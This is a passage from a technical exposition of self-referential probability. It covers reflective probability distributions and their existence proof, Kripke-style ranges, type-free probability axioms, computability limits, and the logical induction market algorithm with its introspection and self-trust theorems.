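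Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) adds the converse that if P assigns any positive probability to a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b. This follows from the principle because if P(φ) were less than a, P would assign probability 1 to Pr(φ) < a, and the same reasoning rules out P(φ) > b. In the comments, Christiano called the lost precision a modest limitation and compared it to programming, where he never relies on exact comparisons of decimal numbers.

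### Why such a distribution exists

The proof involves finding a fixed point in A, the set of coherent distributions over the language with Pr that give T probability 1. A is not empty, because T has a model, and giving probability 1 to every sentence true in that model yields a member of A. It is convex, because a weighted average of two probability measures is a probability measure. It is compact, because it is a closed subset of the compact set of infinite lists of probabilities. It is closed because each coherence condition involves only finitely many sentences, so limits of coherent distributions are coherent.

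Next, map each P in A to the set F(P) of distributions that are right about P. A distribution Q belongs to F(P) if Q is certain that a < Pr(φ) < b whenever a < P(φ) < b. A distribution that belongs to its own set, so that P is in F(P), satisfies the reflection principle. Finding one requires checking Kakutani's conditions:

- F(P) is not empty. Take a model of T and let Pr stand for the function P. Everything that Q has to be certain of is true in this model, so the distribution that gives probability 1 to the model's truths belongs to F(P).
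- F(P) is convex. If two distributions are certain of a sentence, so is any average of them.
- F has a closed graph. Suppose that P₁, P₂, ... approach P, that each Qₙ is right about Pₙ, and that the Qₙ approach Q. If a < P(φ) < b, then a < Pₙ(φ) < b for all large n, so Qₙ is eventually certain that a < Pr(φ) < b, and therefore Q is too.

The last step fails for closed intervals. If P(φ) = 0.8 but every Pₙ(φ) is slightly smaller, the interval from 0.8 to 1 contains the limit and none of the approximations. Every Qₙ may assign probability 1 to the statement that Pr(φ) is less than 0.8, and then so does Q, even though P(φ) = 0.8. With strict inequalities, the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem applies and gives a P that belongs to F(P).

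The argument assumes that T's axioms leave Pr free to stand for any coherent function, so axioms that constrain Pr need a separate check. Christiano gave the example of a set S that contains each x with the same probability that x does not contain itself. Substituting S for x shows that S must contain itself with probability 1/2, a condition that most coherent distributions violate.

### What the principle implies for examples B and C

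In example B, the principle implies that P(G) is exactly 0.8. If P(G) were greater than 0.8, P would assign probability 1 to the statement Pr(G) > 0.8, which implies that G is false, so P(G) would be 0, a contradiction. If P(G) were less than 0.8, P would assign probability 1 to G, which is also a contradiction. The same argument works for any rational threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, so no reflective distribution can use only the values 0 and 1.

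Since G is equivalent to "Pr(G) < 0.8", P gives both statements probability 0.8. The system therefore assigns probability 1 to its probability for G being between 0.7999 and 0.8001, 80% to it being less than 0.8, and 20% to it being 0.8 or more. Yudkowsky works through the case of a 30% threshold. A commenter on the post says a friend studying physics suggested that the answer should resemble a delta function around 30%, a spike with no width. The defensive forecaster in the previous section produces the same split over time.

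This doesn't make 0.8 a correct answer to the original question. The actual probability is exactly 0.8, so the claim that it is less than 0.8 is false. P is consistent with its own uncertain beliefs about Pr. Those beliefs replace the jump at 0.8 with a range of possible values, as Kakutani's theorem requires.

Example C, in which H is equivalent to "Pr(H) > 0.5", has several solutions. If P(H) is greater than 0.5, it must be 1, and if it is less than 0.5, it must be 0. P(H) can also be exactly 0.5, in which case P assigns probability 0.5 to "Pr(H) > 0.5". The reflection principle permits all three values, since a reflective distribution exists for each. For P(H) = 1, for instance, the existence proof still works when A is restricted to distributions that assign H probability 1, because any distribution that correctly describes one of these assigns probability 1 to "Pr(H) > 0.5", and therefore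 to H.

### What the system cannot assert about itself

The reflection principle describes P from outside the theory, but it can also be expressed inside the theory as a single sentence that quantifies over all φ, a and b. Let R be the sentence stating that Pr is coherent, gives probability 1 to T's theorems, and satisfies the principle. No coherent P that satisfies the principle can give R positive probability.

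To see why, suppose P(R) = r > 0, and let K be a sentence equivalent to "Pr(R → K) < 1". We first reason inside the theory, assuming R. If Pr(R → K) were less than 1, then by the principle, Pr would assign probability 1 to this fact, therefore to K, and therefore to R → K, which is a contradiction. So R implies that Pr(R → K) = 1, and hence that K is false. Outside the theory, it follows that R → K is true exactly where R is false, so its probability is 1 − r. This is less than 1, so by the principle, P assigns probability 1 to "Pr(R → K) < 1", and therefore P(K) = 1. But K is false wherever R is true, so P(K) is at most 1 − r.

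The general reflection principle causes this failure, because coherence alone is unproblematic. With PA as the background theory, one can add to the axioms the statement that Pr is coherent and repeat the existence proof. P can also be certain of each correct instance of the form a < Pr(φ) < b. But P cannot give positive probability to the general reflection principle together with its own coherence, so it cannot come to believe both by conditioning on new evidence.

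Löb's theorem imposes a similar limit on proof. If a theory such as PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ", it also proves φ, so it cannot prove that implication for any sentence it does not prove. Yudkowsky was interested in how this limit affects AI systems that build successors. A system that accepts only successors it can prove sound has to give each one a weaker theory than its own.

Probabilities weaken this obstacle. By the definition of H, P assigns probability 1 to "if Pr(H) > 0.5, then H", yet P(H) may be 0, which the analogue of Löb's theorem would rule out. The reflection principle also gives P a limited form of self-trust. For every φ and every rational p from 0 to 1, P assigns probability at least p to the claim "if Pr(φ) > p, then φ". If P(φ) is less than p, P assigns probability 1 to the condition being false, so the claim also has probability 1. Otherwise the claim is at least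 as probable as φ, which has probability at least p. This self-trust applies only to individual sentences, because the result about R prevents P from believing the reflection principle in general. Yudkowsky says that the obstacle remains until someone supplies a computable version of the theory and works through the case of a self-modifying agent.

### Numbers just below 1

Reflective distributions also have to give probability 0 to the ordinary whole numbers as a model of arithmetic. Let G₁ be equivalent to "Pr(G₁) < 1". If P(G₁) were less than 1, the reflection principle would require P to give probability 1 to "Pr(G₁) < 1", and therefore to G₁, which is a contradiction. So P(G₁) = 1, and P gives probability 1 to "Pr(G₁) < 1". By the reflection principle, P also gives probability 1 to the claim that Pr(G₁) exceeds 0.9, and likewise for 0.99, 0.999 and every other ordinary fraction below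 1. Since the measure behind a coherent P is countably additive, all these claims hold together with probability 1. No ordinary number satisfies them all, so the measure gives probability 1 to non-standard models, which contain infinitesimals and whole numbers larger than every ordinary one.

Giving up countable additivity avoids this, since a finitely additive measure on standard models can satisfy the same reflection principle. For a countably additive measure, a comment under Yudkowsky's post outlines an argument that no single model can have positive probability. For any φ with positive probability and any rational p between one third and two thirds of P(φ), there is a sentence S equivalent to "φ is true and Pr(φ and S) < p". The reasoning for example B shows that "φ and S" has probability exactly p, so S splits φ into two parts that are each less than two thirds as probable as φ. Repeating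 the split shrinks the probability of any complete description of a model to 0.

*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) describes the same defect as a failure of Gaifman's condition, which requires the probability that some number has a property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of 0, 1, ..., n has it. The condition fails for the property of being a positive whole number n such that Pr(G₁) < 1 − 1/n. P gives probability 1 to the claim that some number has this property, but for each ordinary n it gives probability 0 to the claim that some number up to n has it.

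### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Philosophers have built a different approach on Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth. In Kripke's construction, no sentence containing the truth predicate starts with a truth value. These sentences gain values in stages. Because "snow is white" is true, "it is true that snow is white" becomes true at the next stage. Values never change once assigned, so the process reaches a fixed point at which another stage adds nothing. The liar sentence ("this sentence is false") never gains a value, because it could gain one only if it already had one.

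Campbell-Moore applies this procedure to a set of possible worlds, each with a probability measure over the worlds. A sentence has probability at least α if it is already true in worlds with total weight at least α, and at most α if it is already false in worlds with total weight at least 1 − α. Let π be the sentence "the probability of π is less than 1/2". π never becomes true or false in any world, so its probability has only the trivial bounds 0 and 1. If a fair coin lands heads in half the worlds by weight, then "heads or π" is true in those worlds and undecided in the others, so its probability is bounded by 0.5 and 1.

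This approach doesn't need non-standard numbers, and it satisfies a suitable version of Gaifman's condition if the measures on worlds are countably additive. However, it gives up some ordinary laws of probability. Campbell-Moore (2016) points out in *Self-Referential Probability* that even "λ or not λ" does not have probability 1, because neither half ever gains a truth value. Campbell-Moore also gives a complete set of axioms and rules for the semantics, but one rule infers that every number has a property from infinitely many premises, one for each number, so no program can check all the proofs.

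The ranges let Campbell-Moore restate introspection, the principle that a system is certain of its own probabilities. The simple form says that if φ has probability at least α, then the claim that it does has probability 1. This contradicts the probability axioms when sentences like π are available, and Michael Caie has used the conflict to argue against the axioms. Campbell-Moore instead adds a truth predicate to the condition, so that if it is *true* that φ has probability at least α, then the claim that it does has probability 1. This version is consistent because it has no effect on claims that never become true. Christiano and his coauthors keep single probabilities and make introspection approximate, while Campbell-Moore keeps introspection exact for claims that have a truth value.

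Banning self-referential sentences would avoid the problem, but Campbell-Moore objects that a language without them cannot easily express "Annie is certain that Billy has some non-extremal degrees of belief", because this quantifies over all sentences. Self-reference can also arise by accident. A candidate for prime minister might say that he doesn't have high credence in anything the next prime minister says today, without knowing that he will win. In an example the thesis adapts from Hilary Greaves, Alice will get a promotion exactly if her degree of belief that she will get it is not at least 1/2. The construction gives her the range from 0 to 1, which is consistent but does not tell her what to expect.

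The thesis develops two alternatives. One replaces each range with a set of probability functions, as in theories of imprecise belief. The other keeps ordinary probability and logic but revises the interpretation of the language over an infinite sequence of stages. Calling any one of these stages correct is hard to justify.

### Axioms for type-free probability

*Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022) starts from axioms instead of a construction. "Type-free" means that the probability predicate applies to sentences that contain it. The basic system, RKf, combines a theory of the rational numbers with the usual laws for finitely additive probability and a rule called Necessitation, which allows one to infer Pr(φ) = 1 from a proof of φ.

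For truth, Necessitation conflicts with Factivity, the principle that whatever is true holds. The same conflict arises for certainty. Let λ be equivalent to "Pr(λ) is not 1". If Pr(λ) = 1, Factivity gives λ, so Pr(λ) is not 1, which is a contradiction. Therefore Pr(λ) is not 1. This proves λ, so Necessitation gives Pr(λ) = 1, which is again a contradiction. Cieśliński and colleagues reject Factivity. Losing it matters little for probability because a rational person can be certain of something false.

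Even without Factivity, introspection leads to contradiction. Suppose we add the axiom that if Pr(φ) = 1, then Pr(Pr(φ) = 1) = 1. The system assigns probability 1 to the statement that if Pr(λ) = 1 then λ is false. If Pr(λ) were 1, the new axiom would give probability 1 to Pr(λ) = 1, and therefore to λ being false, which is impossible. So Pr(λ) is not 1. This proves λ, and Necessitation then gives Pr(λ) = 1, a contradiction. The corresponding axiom for probabilities below 1 also leads to contradiction. The converse of the first axiom, that if Pr(Pr(φ) = 1) = 1 then Pr(φ) = 1, is consistent.

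Cieśliński and colleagues also show that no consistent extension S of RKf can prove that everything provable in S has probability 1, although once S proves a sentence, Necessitation lets it prove that the sentence has probability 1. If S proved the general claim, it would refute a sentence equivalent to "I am provable in S and my probability is not 1", and so prove that this sentence has probability 0. By the general claim, S would then prove that the sentence is unprovable. This amounts to S proving its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent system can do. Replacing proof with probability therefore doesn't remove Gödel's limits on a system that reasons about both.

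### How close a program can come

The existence proof gives no method for finding a reflective distribution. Even without reflection, no program can compute a coherent distribution that gives probability 1 to the theorems of PA. Suppose a program printed each probability to within 0.1. As in example B, let N be a sentence equivalent to "the program prints a number below 0.5 for N". Here PA can prove or refute N, because it can verify what a program prints once it halts. If the number is below 0.5, PA proves N, so the program should have printed at least 0.9. If it is 0.5 or more, PA refutes N, so the program should have printed at most 0.1.

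Mercier and colleagues determine how far such distributions are from being computable. They start from Hilary Putnam's project of an inductive logic that could serve as the design for a learning machine, with a language rich enough for science and probabilities that a machine can find. They prove that Gaifman's condition makes this impossible. A coherent distribution that gives PA probability 1 and satisfies the condition must give probability 1 to every arithmetical truth and 0 to every falsehood. This is because PA settles the claims that a finite calculation can check, and Gaifman's condition then fixes the probabilities of sentences with one quantifier, two quantifiers and so on. An arithmetical formula that defined the distribution would therefore define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. The usual assumption that every model has the ordinary numbers as its domain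 has the same effect, because it implies Gaifman's condition. Every arithmetically definable alternative to reflective distributions therefore also fails the condition.

Without Gaifman's condition, some coherent distributions are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to each probability without ever indicating how close they are. The construction goes through all sentences in order and accepts each one unless PA and the sentences accepted so far refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. Accepted sentences receive probability 1 and the rest 0. A program can treat each sentence as unrefuted until it finds a refutation, then revise its guesses. Averaging several such distributions with different starting assumptions produces intermediate probabilities that can change with evidence.

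Mercier and colleagues also prove that no coherent distribution of this kind can be approximated only from below or only from above. Lower bounds on the probabilities of a sentence and its negation also give upper bounds, so the distribution would be computable. They conclude that limit-computable probabilities are useless to finite reasoners because, unlike statistical methods that work in the limit, they come with no rates of convergence. This conclusion applies only to the limit, and the guesses along the way may have useful properties, as the daily prices of a logical inductor do.

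A similar search can find a reflective distribution in the limit. Any failure of coherence or of the reflection principle shows up in finitely many probabilities known to finite precision. The reflection principle fails when P(φ) is strictly between a and b but the probability of "a < Pr(φ) < b" is less than 1. A program can list rough candidates in a fixed order and always guess the first one that hasn't yet failed. The existence proof guarantees that there is always such a candidate, and compactness ensures that the remaining approximations lead to an actual distribution.

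Even so, the uncertainty of a predictor with limited time disappears in the limit. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, point out that a coherent distribution must give probability 1 to the output of every computation that halts. In example A, it therefore gives probability 1 to the correct digits of π that make up u. If u is 0.3, the sentence is true exactly when 0.3 is below 0.1 + 0.8q, which means q is greater than 0.25. This has the same form as example C, so the reflection principle permits 0, 0.25 and 1. The answer of 0.5 depended on uncertainty about the digits. *Inductive Coherence* proposes using approximations to coherent distributions to model uncertainty about computations.

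## Logical induction: a market that prices claims about its own prices

The answer of 0.5 in example A depends on not knowing the digits, so only a predictor that has not yet computed them can give it. Garrabrant and colleagues describe such a predictor by its probabilities on day 1, day 2 and so on, and treat each probability as a price. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A predictor that gives a sentence probability 0.7 must buy and sell shares in it at 70 cents. If a fast program can detect errors in the probabilities, it can make money by trading against them. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices from which no fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

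### Theorems, shares and traders

The market's information about mathematics comes from a deductive process, a program that publishes a finite list of theorems each day and never withdraws any. In the standard example, the program publishes on day n every theorem with a PA proof of at most n characters. The market must price most theorems long before they appear on the list.

A trader is a program that produces an order for each day, stating how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell. The quantities are formulas that may refer to every price up to and including that day's, and may use rational constants, addition, multiplication, maxima and a form of division that cannot divide by zero. For example, one trader compares a sentence φ with its double negation, "not not φ". If the prices are 42 and 47 cents, it buys 0.05 shares of the cheaper sentence and sells 0.05 shares of the more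 expensive one. The two holdings cancel in any consistent world, so the trader keeps a quarter of a cent. If the prices are equal, it doesn't trade.

All these formulas are continuous, so a small change in price can't make an order jump. Defensive forecasting requires its sceptic to bet continuously for the same reason. Let Gₙ be a sentence equivalent to "the price of Gₙ on day n is below 0.8". This gives a copy of example B for each day. A trader that bought a share whenever the price was below 0.8 and sold one otherwise would win at every price, and no price would make it stop. A continuous trader can only approximate this strategy. Its order might fall from one share bought at 0.79 to one share sold at 0.81, so it must be zero at some price in between.

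Traders also have limited time. A trader is efficiently computable if it can write out its order for day n in a number of steps polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit, such as n² steps, would give a faster but less capable inductor.

### The criterion

Deciding whether a trader is making money requires valuing shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. The definition uses the value of the trader's holdings in every plausible world, meaning every assignment of true and false to sentences that agrees with the theorems published so far and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

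Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, the shares are worthless in some plausible worlds, so the trader risks 50 cents a day. Afterwards, every share is worth $1 in all plausible worlds, and the trader's gain grows by 50 cents a day without limit. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved. If PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, then ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once the proof of "φ or ψ" appears, they are worth at least $10 together in every plausible world.

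The criterion relaxes a requirement from an older argument for the probability axioms, which says that a rational person should never accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* repeats Ellery Eells's objection that a bookmaker could build such a set just by knowing a logical fact that the other person doesn't. Avoiding every such loss would therefore require knowing all of logic. The criterion allows some losses and considers only bookmakers with limited computing time.

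Several properties hold because a trader could exploit the market if they failed. Suppose the price of some sentence kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 and back. A trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at each high, gaining at least 20 cents per swing while never holding more than one share. Every price therefore converges. By a similar argument, the limiting prices are coherent.

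Other traders make the prices accurate before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and PA can prove this for each input separately, by a very long calculation, but not for all inputs at once. If the market kept pricing such claims below 99 cents, a trader could buy one, wait for its proof, collect the profit and repeat. The price of the nth claim on day n therefore tends to $1, however much later its proof appears. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that a program can write down in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

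If the truth values in a sequence look random to all the traders, the price tends to the frequency of true sentences. The theorem also covers frequencies that depend continuously on the price, so it applies to example A. Suppose that each day has its own stretch of digits, too far out for any trader to compute, and its own copy of the question. At a price of 0.7, the sentences are true with frequency 0.66, so selling gains 4 cents a share on average. At a price of 0.3, the frequency is 0.34, so buying gains 4 cents. The price tends to 0.5, the only price at which neither trade gains anything on average. The price of each sentence still goes to 0 or 1 later, when someone finishes the calculation.

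### How the algorithm finds prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm must keep infinitely many traders from exploiting the market, but it can do only a finite computation each day. It therefore combines the traders into one and sets prices that this combined trader cannot exploit.

No program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time. The algorithm therefore lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial. It runs each program for at most the number of steps its polynomial allows, and if this doesn't yield a valid order, the trader makes no trade that day. Every efficiently computable trader appears on this list. The kth trader joins on day k, so the pool is always finite.

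The pool needs budgets because one trader's unlimited losses could otherwise cancel another's unlimited gains. It contains a copy of each trader with a budget of $1, another with a budget of $2, and so on. The algorithm scales down any order that could leave a copy with budget b with a net loss of more than b dollars in some plausible world. Past gains count towards what a copy may risk, so successful traders can place larger orders. The copy of trader k with budget b enters the pool with weight 2^(−k−b). Together, the copies can never lose more than $2, which is the weighted sum of their budgets.

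The algorithm's other main part, the market maker, receives the pool's order as a formula in today's prices and looks for prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing. The existence proof uses a map that adjusts prices:

new price = old price + net number of shares ordered,

with results above 1 cut to 1 and results below 0 raised to 0. Adding a number of shares to a price looks odd, but the map only has to move each price in the right direction. It is continuous because the orders are, and it maps a cube with one dimension per traded sentence into itself. Brouwer's theorem therefore gives a price vector that the map leaves unchanged. At such a vector, the pool doesn't trade a sentence unless its price is 1 and the pool is buying, or its price is 0 and the pool is selling. Buying at $1 or selling at $0 can't make a profit in any world.

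Suppose two traders in the pool trade a sentence with price q. One orders 0.6 − q shares, and the other orders 3(0.9 − q). Their combined order is 3.3 − 4q, which is zero at q = 0.825. This price is an average of their estimates, 0.6 and 0.9, with three times as much weight on the trader who bets three times as heavily. At this price, the first trader sells 0.225 shares to the second. If the sentence is true, the first loses about 4 cents to the second. Over many such trades, budgets stop the traders who keep losing, and the prices increasingly reflect the others.

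The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the market maker uses an approximation. On day n, it tries lists of rational prices one by one, eventually covering them all if necessary, until it finds one at which the pool gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. On day 10 the limit is about a tenth of a cent. In the example, a price of 0.82 leaves a net order of 0.02 shares, which would gain 0.36 cents if the sentence were true, so the market maker rejects it. A price of 0.824 leaves a possible gain of 0.07 cents, which is within the limit. The search always ends, because rational prices close enough to the exact fixed point pass the test.

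Over all days, the pool gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 dollar. If any efficiently computable trader could exploit the market, one of its budgeted copies could too, and the pool owns a fixed fraction of that copy's gains. Since the rest of the pool can lose at most $2, the pool would also gain without limit, contradicting the $1 bound. The same accounting limits the gains of a copy of trader k with budget b to less than 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars. For trader 10 with a budget of $1, the limit is $6,144, but for trader 100 it is about 8 × 10^30 dollars. The market may have to make a very large number of mistakes before this bound forces it to correct a pattern that only trader 100 exploits.

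### Two different fixed points

Each day, the market maker finds a vector of prices that is a fixed point of the price-adjusting map. At these prices, the day's orders can gain almost nothing. Examples A, B and C concern a different fixed point, where the report on a question agrees with the truth that the report produces.

The market maker does not check for agreement of the second kind. It treats sentences as labels and checks the pool's gains in every assignment of truth values, including inconsistent ones. Given the same orders, it would price Gₙ the same way as a sentence about prime numbers. On a day when no trader in the pool trades Gₙ, the algorithm gives it a price of 0, which meets the market maker's condition even though it makes Gₙ true.

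Because the market is a program, the claim that a certain price is above 0.7 on day n is an ordinary claim about a program's output. Arithmetic can already express such claims, whereas the reflective distributions of the previous section needed an extra symbol for their own probabilities. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* notes, this replaces the special belief operators used in many logics of knowledge. The deductive process eventually runs the market's program and publishes the result, and anyone who bet correctly on it gets paid. The market's predictions of its own prices come to agree with those prices over time, because traders would profit if they didn't.

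### Knowing today's prices

A trader's formulas can refer to today's prices, so it can easily bet on them. Suppose φ costs 75 cents today, but the sentence "φ costs more than 70 cents today" costs only 40 cents. A trader can use φ's price to decide to buy that sentence, which the deductive process will later confirm. If this kept happening, the trader would exploit the market.

Because the trader's order can't jump at 70 cents, it has to increase gradually just above the threshold, so the resulting guarantee has a margin of error. Let φ₁, φ₂, ... be sentences that a program can write down in polynomial time. Let aₙ and bₙ be the ends of an interval, which may themselves depend continuously on the prices, and let δₙ be any efficiently computable sequence of positive rational margins that tends to 0. Write Pₙ for the price on day n. The introspection theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues says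 that there are positive errors εₙ, also tending to 0, such that on every day n:

- if Pₙ(φₙ) is between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, then the price of "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ" is above 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is outside the interval from aₙ − δₙ to bₙ + δₙ, then the price of "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ" is below εₙ.

For the interval from 0.6 to 0.7 and a margin of 1/n, the theorem on day 100 covers prices between 0.61 and 0.69, below 0.59, and above 0.71. It doesn't cover the two strips of width 0.02 around the endpoints, which narrow as the days pass but never disappear. The theorem resembles the reflection principle, with near certainty in place of certainty and a margin in place of strict inequalities. A reflective distribution satisfies the principle for every sentence at once, whereas a market may badly misprice claims about its own prices for a long time before εₙ becomes small.

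In example C, Hₙ is equivalent to "the price of Hₙ on day n is above 0.5". For large n, the theorem allows only prices close to 0, 0.5 or 1, the same three values that the reflection principle allows. Traders have nothing to gain at prices near 0 or near 1, so the criterion permits either. This makes it possible to steer an inductor towards a chosen belief.

### Example B in the market

The paradox-resistance theorem gives a single answer for example B. If p is a rational number strictly between 0 and 1, and for each n the nth sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that its own price on day n is below p, then that price tends to p as n grows.

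To see why, take p = 0.8 and suppose the price of Gₙ on day n were 0.75 or lower on infinitely many days. A trader could buy a share on each of those days. Gₙ would be true because the price is below 0.8, so each share would be worth $1 once the deductive process had run the market's program, and the trader would gain at least 25 cents. If the price were instead 0.85 or higher on infinitely many days, the trader could sell a share on each of those days. Gₙ would then be false, and the trader would keep at least 85 cents per share.

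The trader also has to obey the rules on risk and continuity. Until the deductive process settles a trade, the trader loses money on it in some plausible worlds. It therefore waits for old trades to settle before making many new ones, which keeps the total at risk small. It also increases its orders gradually, from nothing at a price of 0.8 to a full share at 0.75 or 0.85. If the price were more than 0.05 away from 0.8 on infinitely many days, this trader would still gain without limit at bounded risk, so a logical inductor can have only finitely many such days. The same is true for any smaller margin, so the price converges to 0.8.

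At these prices, the fraction of true sentences among G₁, ..., Gₙ keeps returning close to 80%. A trader that bought a share every day at about 80 cents would gain about 20 cents when Gₙ was true and lose about 80 cents when it was false, so it would roughly break even if 80% of the sentences were true. If 90% were true from some day on, it would gain about 10 cents a day on average. The general result is called recurring unbiasedness. If each day gets a weight between 0 and 1 from an efficiently computable formula that is continuous in the prices, and the weights add up to infinity, then the weighted average of price minus truth value comes arbitrarily close to 0 again and again, and if it converges, it converges to 0. The 80% figure follows from weighting all days equally.

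The theorem doesn't say that the share settles there. Garrabrant and colleagues explain why with a different sequence, whose sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on. A distant digit of π decides whether the sentences in a group are all true or all false. For someone who can't compute the digits, 50% is the right price for each sentence. But each group, when it ends, makes up about 90% of all the sentences so far, so the running share of true sentences never settles. The share does converge if we count only days that are far enough apart for a trader to work out each result before the next such day. For Gₙ, the gaps must be long enough to run the market's own program, and the share of true sentences on those days tends to 80%.

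Recurring unbiasedness also implies that the price comes extremely close to 0.8. The argument uses a weight that is 0 when the price is at least 0.8, 1 when the price is at least 2^(−n) below 0.8, and linear in between. Whenever this weight is positive, Gₙ is true and its price is at least 0.2 too low. The weighted average error is therefore never near 0, so by the theorem the weights must have a finite sum. The same argument works for prices above 0.8. So from some day onwards, the price of Gₙ on day n is within 2^(−n) of 0.8. If this holds by day 50, the price that day agrees with 0.8 to about 15 decimal places. Any other margin that a program can write down in polynomial time would also work.

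The truth of Gₙ then depends on decimals too small for a trader's formula to react to. The price is slightly below 0.8 about four times in five, and the sentence is true. Otherwise the price is 0.8 or slightly above, and the sentence is false. A discontinuous test would immediately find that every sentence priced below 0.8 is true, but no test the traders can carry out finds this pattern.

The defensive forecaster produces the same split, and the market's beliefs about its own price resemble those of the reflective distribution. However, a reflective distribution gives its sentence G probability 0.8 permanently, while each Gₙ is about the price on one day. Once that day has passed, anyone with enough computing time can calculate the price to the necessary precision, and the later prices of Gₙ then converge to 1 or 0.

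### Trusting later prices

To estimate a price that the market hasn't set yet, Garrabrant and colleagues define expected values for quantities between 0 and 1. On day n, the expected value of X is the average price of the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", ..., "X > (n − 1)/n". If n = 4 and the prices reflect certainty that X is 0.6, they are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the expected value is 0.75. The rounding error is at most 1/n. This definition always gives a number between 0 and 1, even if the market's prices don't yet reflect the fact that X can have only one value.

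Let f(n) be a day after n that a program can compute in time polynomial in f(n). As n grows, the price of φₙ on day n approaches the market's expected value, on day n, for the price of φₙ on day f(n). Suppose φₙ costs 30 cents on day n but its expected later price is 50 cents. A trader could buy a share of φₙ for 30 cents and sell, for a total of 50 cents, a bundle containing 1/n of a share in each of the n sentences about the later price. On day f(n), it could sell the share of φₙ at that day's price, and the bundle would oblige it to pay out nearly the same amount. The trader would keep about 20 cents whatever the later price was, so such gaps can't persist indefinitely in a logical inductor.

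The self-trust theorem goes further and considers cases in which the later price is high. Roughly, if the market learned that it would later give φₙ a probability above 0.95, it would now give φₙ a probability of at least 0.95, even if its current price for φₙ is low. Taken literally, this fails for a sentence equivalent to "my price on day f(n) is below 0.5", because a later price of 0.5 or more makes it false.

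The theorem avoids this problem with a soft threshold. Let w be a number that depends on the later price. It is 0 if that price is at most p, 1 if it is above p + δₙ, and in between it rises in a straight line. Let φₙ count as 1 if true and 0 if false. The theorem says that, up to an error that tends to 0,

expected value of (φₙ × w) ≥ p × expected value of w.

If the expected value of w isn't close to 0, dividing by it gives a lower bound of about p on the probability of φₙ, weighted most heavily on cases in which the later price is well above p. The theorem uses expected values because w can be anything between 0 and 1, so the product isn't a claim with a single probability.

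For the sentence about 0.5, the left side is 0, because φₙ is false whenever w is positive. With a sharp threshold, w would be 1 whenever the later price was 0.5 or more, which has a probability of about 50% at today's prices. The right side would then be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the inequality would fail. With the soft threshold, the later price is so close to 0.5 that w is nearly 0 even when the price is slightly above. The right side is then close to 0 as well, and the inequality holds. The market can therefore trust its later prices in general and still correct them on sentences that make them wrong.

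This trust is not a proof that the prices are sound, and the market treats PA, the theory behind its list of theorems, similarly. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, the market's price on day n for "PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. But its limiting price for "PA is consistent" is strictly between 0 and 1, as it is for every sentence that PA can neither prove nor refute. If the price fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, and so on. It would collect ever more shares for a total of $1, and there would always be a plausible world in which all of them paid out.

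### Slow learning and single questions

None of these theorems gives a day by which the market will have learned a pattern, and this is partly unavoidable. Suppose a program could calculate, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of 1. One could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a day after the calculated one on which the price is outside the margin. The price of a non-theorem has a limit below 1, so for some margin it would eventually be outside, and one of the two searches would always end. But no program can decide provability in PA, so no program can calculate these days.

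The guarantees also concern infinite sequences and don't determine any single price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days never stops a market from being a logical inductor. A market may therefore price G₂₃ at 0 on day 23, which makes G₂₃ true, and still satisfy every theorem above. This matters for Levine's proposal to use the price of a claim such as "the other program will cooperate" when two programs meet and neither has yet proved what the other will do. If they meet only once, the theory doesn't guarantee a sensible price. Inspecting the algorithm may not help much either, since *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* concedes that the way an inductor updates its beliefs is "not very transparent".

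The algorithm is also far too slow to use. If the pool trades 100 sentences and the market maker considers only whole-cent prices, there are about 10^200 lists of prices to search. Garrabrant and colleagues do not give an exact running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers. They describe the algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical.

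Example B rules out a faster search that would bring the running time down to that of the traders. Suppose a program could calculate the price of Gₙ on day n in polynomial time. A trader could then run that program before placing its order, buying one share if the price was below 0.8 and selling one otherwise. This order is a fixed number that doesn't refer to the market's prices, so the continuity rule doesn't restrict it. The trader would win every time and exploit the market, as long as it waited for old trades to settle. The continuity rule therefore protects the market only because the traders are too slow to compute its prices, and no logical inductor for a theory like PA can compute all its prices in polynomial time.

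## Polynomial-time estimators that estimate functions of themselves

A logical inductor cannot run as fast as the traders it has to resist. Kosoy instead limits the predictor's running time and asks for the most accurate reports any program can give within that limit. This predictor, called an estimator, covers one specified family of questions rather than every sentence of a language. In general it also needs a short hint that it may be unable to compute. For self-referential questions, the hint is random in the existence proof.

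### The best estimator within a time limit

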